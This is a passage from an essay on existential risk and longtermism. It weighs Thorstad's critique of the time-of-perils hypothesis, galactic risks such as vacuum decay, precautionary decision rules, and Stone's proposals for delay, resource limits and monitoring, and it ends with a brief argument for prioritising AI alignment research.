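| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | Peril lasts 10 centuries | Peril lasts 50 centuries |
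|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for the middle of the first column, but the formula gives 16.) A long perilous period ruins the gain because humanity would probably not survive it. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of death every day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, you will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time you have.

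He doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. If greater international unity led governments to count everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens', the governments of large countries would value safety at most 20 times as much, because those countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's population. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks.

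A commenter on a forum post about *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that richer societies will spend more on staying alive, until reducing the risk further costs more than it is worth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has built a similar model. Thorstad considers the model one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of it seems to come from new technology.

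### Is a small chance of a safe future enough?

Chappell's main reply is that even a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true makes the expected stakes high, if the stakes would be enormous were it true. The table supports this argument as long as the chance isn't too small. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is otherwise worth about 0.1v. A 1% credence in the safest, shortest case would add 1.6v to that, while a credence of one in a million would add almost nothing.

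Thorstad answers that a credence of 1% needs an argument too. The largest estimates rely on a version of the hypothesis that combines several claims: risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will stay low for perhaps a billion years. Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the original paper had not argued that the probability was negligible. Both points are fair, and the remaining disagreement is about how much credence the hypothesis deserves.

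In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) lists 18 premises that may be needed for the most popular version, in which well-designed AI ends the time of perils. They include that AI can solve the other existential risks and that the resulting future will be good. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 1.8%. At 70% each, it would be 0.16%. Bernard warns that some premises may be unnecessary, and several are probably correlated, so these figures may be too low. He considers a credence below 1% reasonable.

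Risk may not have to fall as sharply as Thorstad's version requires. Another commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* realised that a risk of about 1/n in century n would be low enough for a very long future, after first objecting that the estimates for later centuries would have to be absurdly low. If that pattern began in the tenth century from now, a civilisation that reached it could expect about 125 more centuries over the following billion years. That number isn't astronomical, but the expected value of those centuries would be if each were also worth more than the last.

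Galactic dangers seem to rule out a time of perils, meaning a period of high risk followed by much lower risk. In the earlier example of 10¹¹ star systems, the total risk never falls, and the civilisation lasts only about ten centuries on average.

But each of those centuries would contain 10¹¹ inhabited systems. If every system has the same chance p of destroying everyone in a century, the civilisation can expect about 1/p system-centuries before it is destroyed, however quickly it expands. If p is one in a trillion and each system-century is worth v, the expected value is about a trillion v. If humanity first has to survive two centuries with a 20% risk in each, removing this century's risk would add about 160 billion v. So permanent galactic risks limit the stakes but don't necessarily make them small. This still assumes that humanity reaches the stars and that life on each system is good.

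### Deciding without a probability

Some legal scholars have looked for decision rules that don't require a probability. Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, because the ban itself may cause serious harm. He proposes a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, people would choose the option with the least bad worst case, while also considering what they would lose by taking the precaution.

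The rule is useful when only one option could lead to catastrophe. But vacuum decay could end a civilisation that had spread across the galaxy, and an ordinary disaster could end one that stayed on Earth. If extinction is the worst case either way, the rule can't help people choose between expanding and staying at home. It also needs a test of plausibility, or people would have to obey anyone who threatened a bad enough catastrophe, however implausible the threat.

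Some people consider a future full of suffering worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that if longtermists are right about value, a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes favour an early extinction. Extreme caution about one catastrophe could therefore motivate someone to cause another, such as vacuum decay.

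Posner works backwards from what governments spend. If a country spends $6 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $600 trillion, it is acting as if the spending lowers the yearly risk by at least one in 100 million. Officials can then ask whether that assumption is reasonable. But they have to put a price on the loss first. With Johnson's highest figure of nearly $4 septillion, the same spending makes sense even if it lowers the yearly risk by only about one in 10¹⁸.

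### Delay and reflection

One proposal is to delay interstellar missions so that independent civilisations don't multiply before anyone knows whether the dangers are real. Even if every star system matters, a delay would lose little. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose roughly one part in five million. Settlement within the solar system could continue, which would provide backups against local disasters.

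Delaying expansion is useless unless people use the time to reduce each system's risk. If that risk stays the same, a later expansion leads to the same expected number of system-centuries before ruin. A ban would also have to cover everyone who could launch a ship, and its enforcers could use it to stop rivals or dissidents from leaving.

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone adds that delay would be riskier if aliens exist, because a small, cautious civilisation might have no influence over how others manage the same dangers.

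People could use the delay for what some philosophers call a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. Stone gives Antarctica as an example of how much goals can change. Governments once expected to use it for mining, territory and military advantage, but now protect it mainly for science and wildlife. If reflection led nearly everyone to reject dangerous experiments, it would reduce the risk in every later settlement.

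Somebody would have to decide who takes part, what counts as a conclusion and when the period ends. A government could keep postponing the end, or suppress opponents in the name of keeping options open. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can make humanity safe before deciding what it has to lose. Their objection applies here too, because the rules that protect the reflection would already favour some values over others.

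### Limits and monitoring

Stone suggests limiting how much energy and matter any one civilisation may own, so that none has enough to start a galactic catastrophe. An enforcer with far greater resources would stop anyone who exceeded the limit. Neighbouring civilisations could instead combine against offenders. He doubts this would work for long among billions of civilisations, since a few could agree to ignore the limit and pool their resources.

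The energy limit also works only if the catastrophe takes a great deal of energy to cause. Stone assumes that vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star, but Strumia's electron beams would need only about as much energy as five litres of petrol. If that scheme works, the difficulty is building an enormous, precise accelerator, so the limit would have to cover machines as well as energy. A limit strict enough to prevent every machine that might conceivably trigger the decay could leave settlers very poor.

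Monitoring could be more selective. Stone quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion that every settlement have built-in machines that look only for signs of a dangerous experiment, alert others if they find any, and delete everything else they record. An accelerator larger than a planet should be easy to notice, but a malicious program would be much harder to find without reading everyone's private data. Because signals cross the galaxy slowly, local machines or officials would also need the power to act on their own.

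Bostrom proposed a planetary surveillance system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In its extreme form, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs of a dangerous project, and officials would investigate suspicious cases. Cremer and Kemp objected to proposals like this because people could cause one catastrophe with powers created to prevent another. Some physical defences have a similar problem. *High risk, low reward* points out that a technology able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

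A galactic enforcer would be worse because nobody could flee or overthrow it. Stone acknowledges that it might become corrupt, change its values or start a galactic catastrophe itself, and that authoritarian control might make vast suffering more likely. Suppose the galaxy has a 25% chance of destroying itself without monitoring and a 12.5% chance with it. If monitoring also had a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, it would barely be worth having. If the tyranny filled the galaxy with tortured minds, monitoring could easily be worse than doing nothing.

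Other plans limit independence so that the enforcer isn't needed. Identical AI systems could run every settlement, robots could collect resources from systems where nobody lives, or people could live in virtual worlds with no control over anything outside. Each plan would reduce the number of people able to cause a disaster, but would give most of the power to whoever designed the machines. One shared fault could also affect every settlement at once.

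### Research, and what Stone would do first

Further physics research requires the fewest resources of the proposals, since theorists could already check the suggested ways of triggering vacuum decay. People could drop much of the case for policing a galaxy if every method failed, and would know which machines to watch for if one worked. The main danger is that a convincing calculation would also show people how to build such a machine. Theorists could reduce this risk by having a small group review a result before they publish it, though secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. Research seems much safer now, while nobody can build the machines, than it would be once somebody can.

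Stone thinks detailed plans for a galaxy are premature. Nobody knows which dangers are real, how much energy they would require, whether defence will beat attack, or whether aliens exist. He expects any plan made today to be very bad, and if people manage to build a superintelligent AI safely, he expects it to replace the plan. He still sees some value in planning, because it may draw attention to early decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as treaties that shape who controls space.

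He thinks AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is the more tractable problem. Researchers can test alignment methods on existing systems, which they can't do with a galactic constitution. Misaligned AI could also end humanity's prospects long before interstellar travel begins. The argument that alignment would protect the galaxy for billions of years depends on many of Bernard's premises, but alignment research may be worthwhile without that argument. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough for its benefits to people alive today to justify it.
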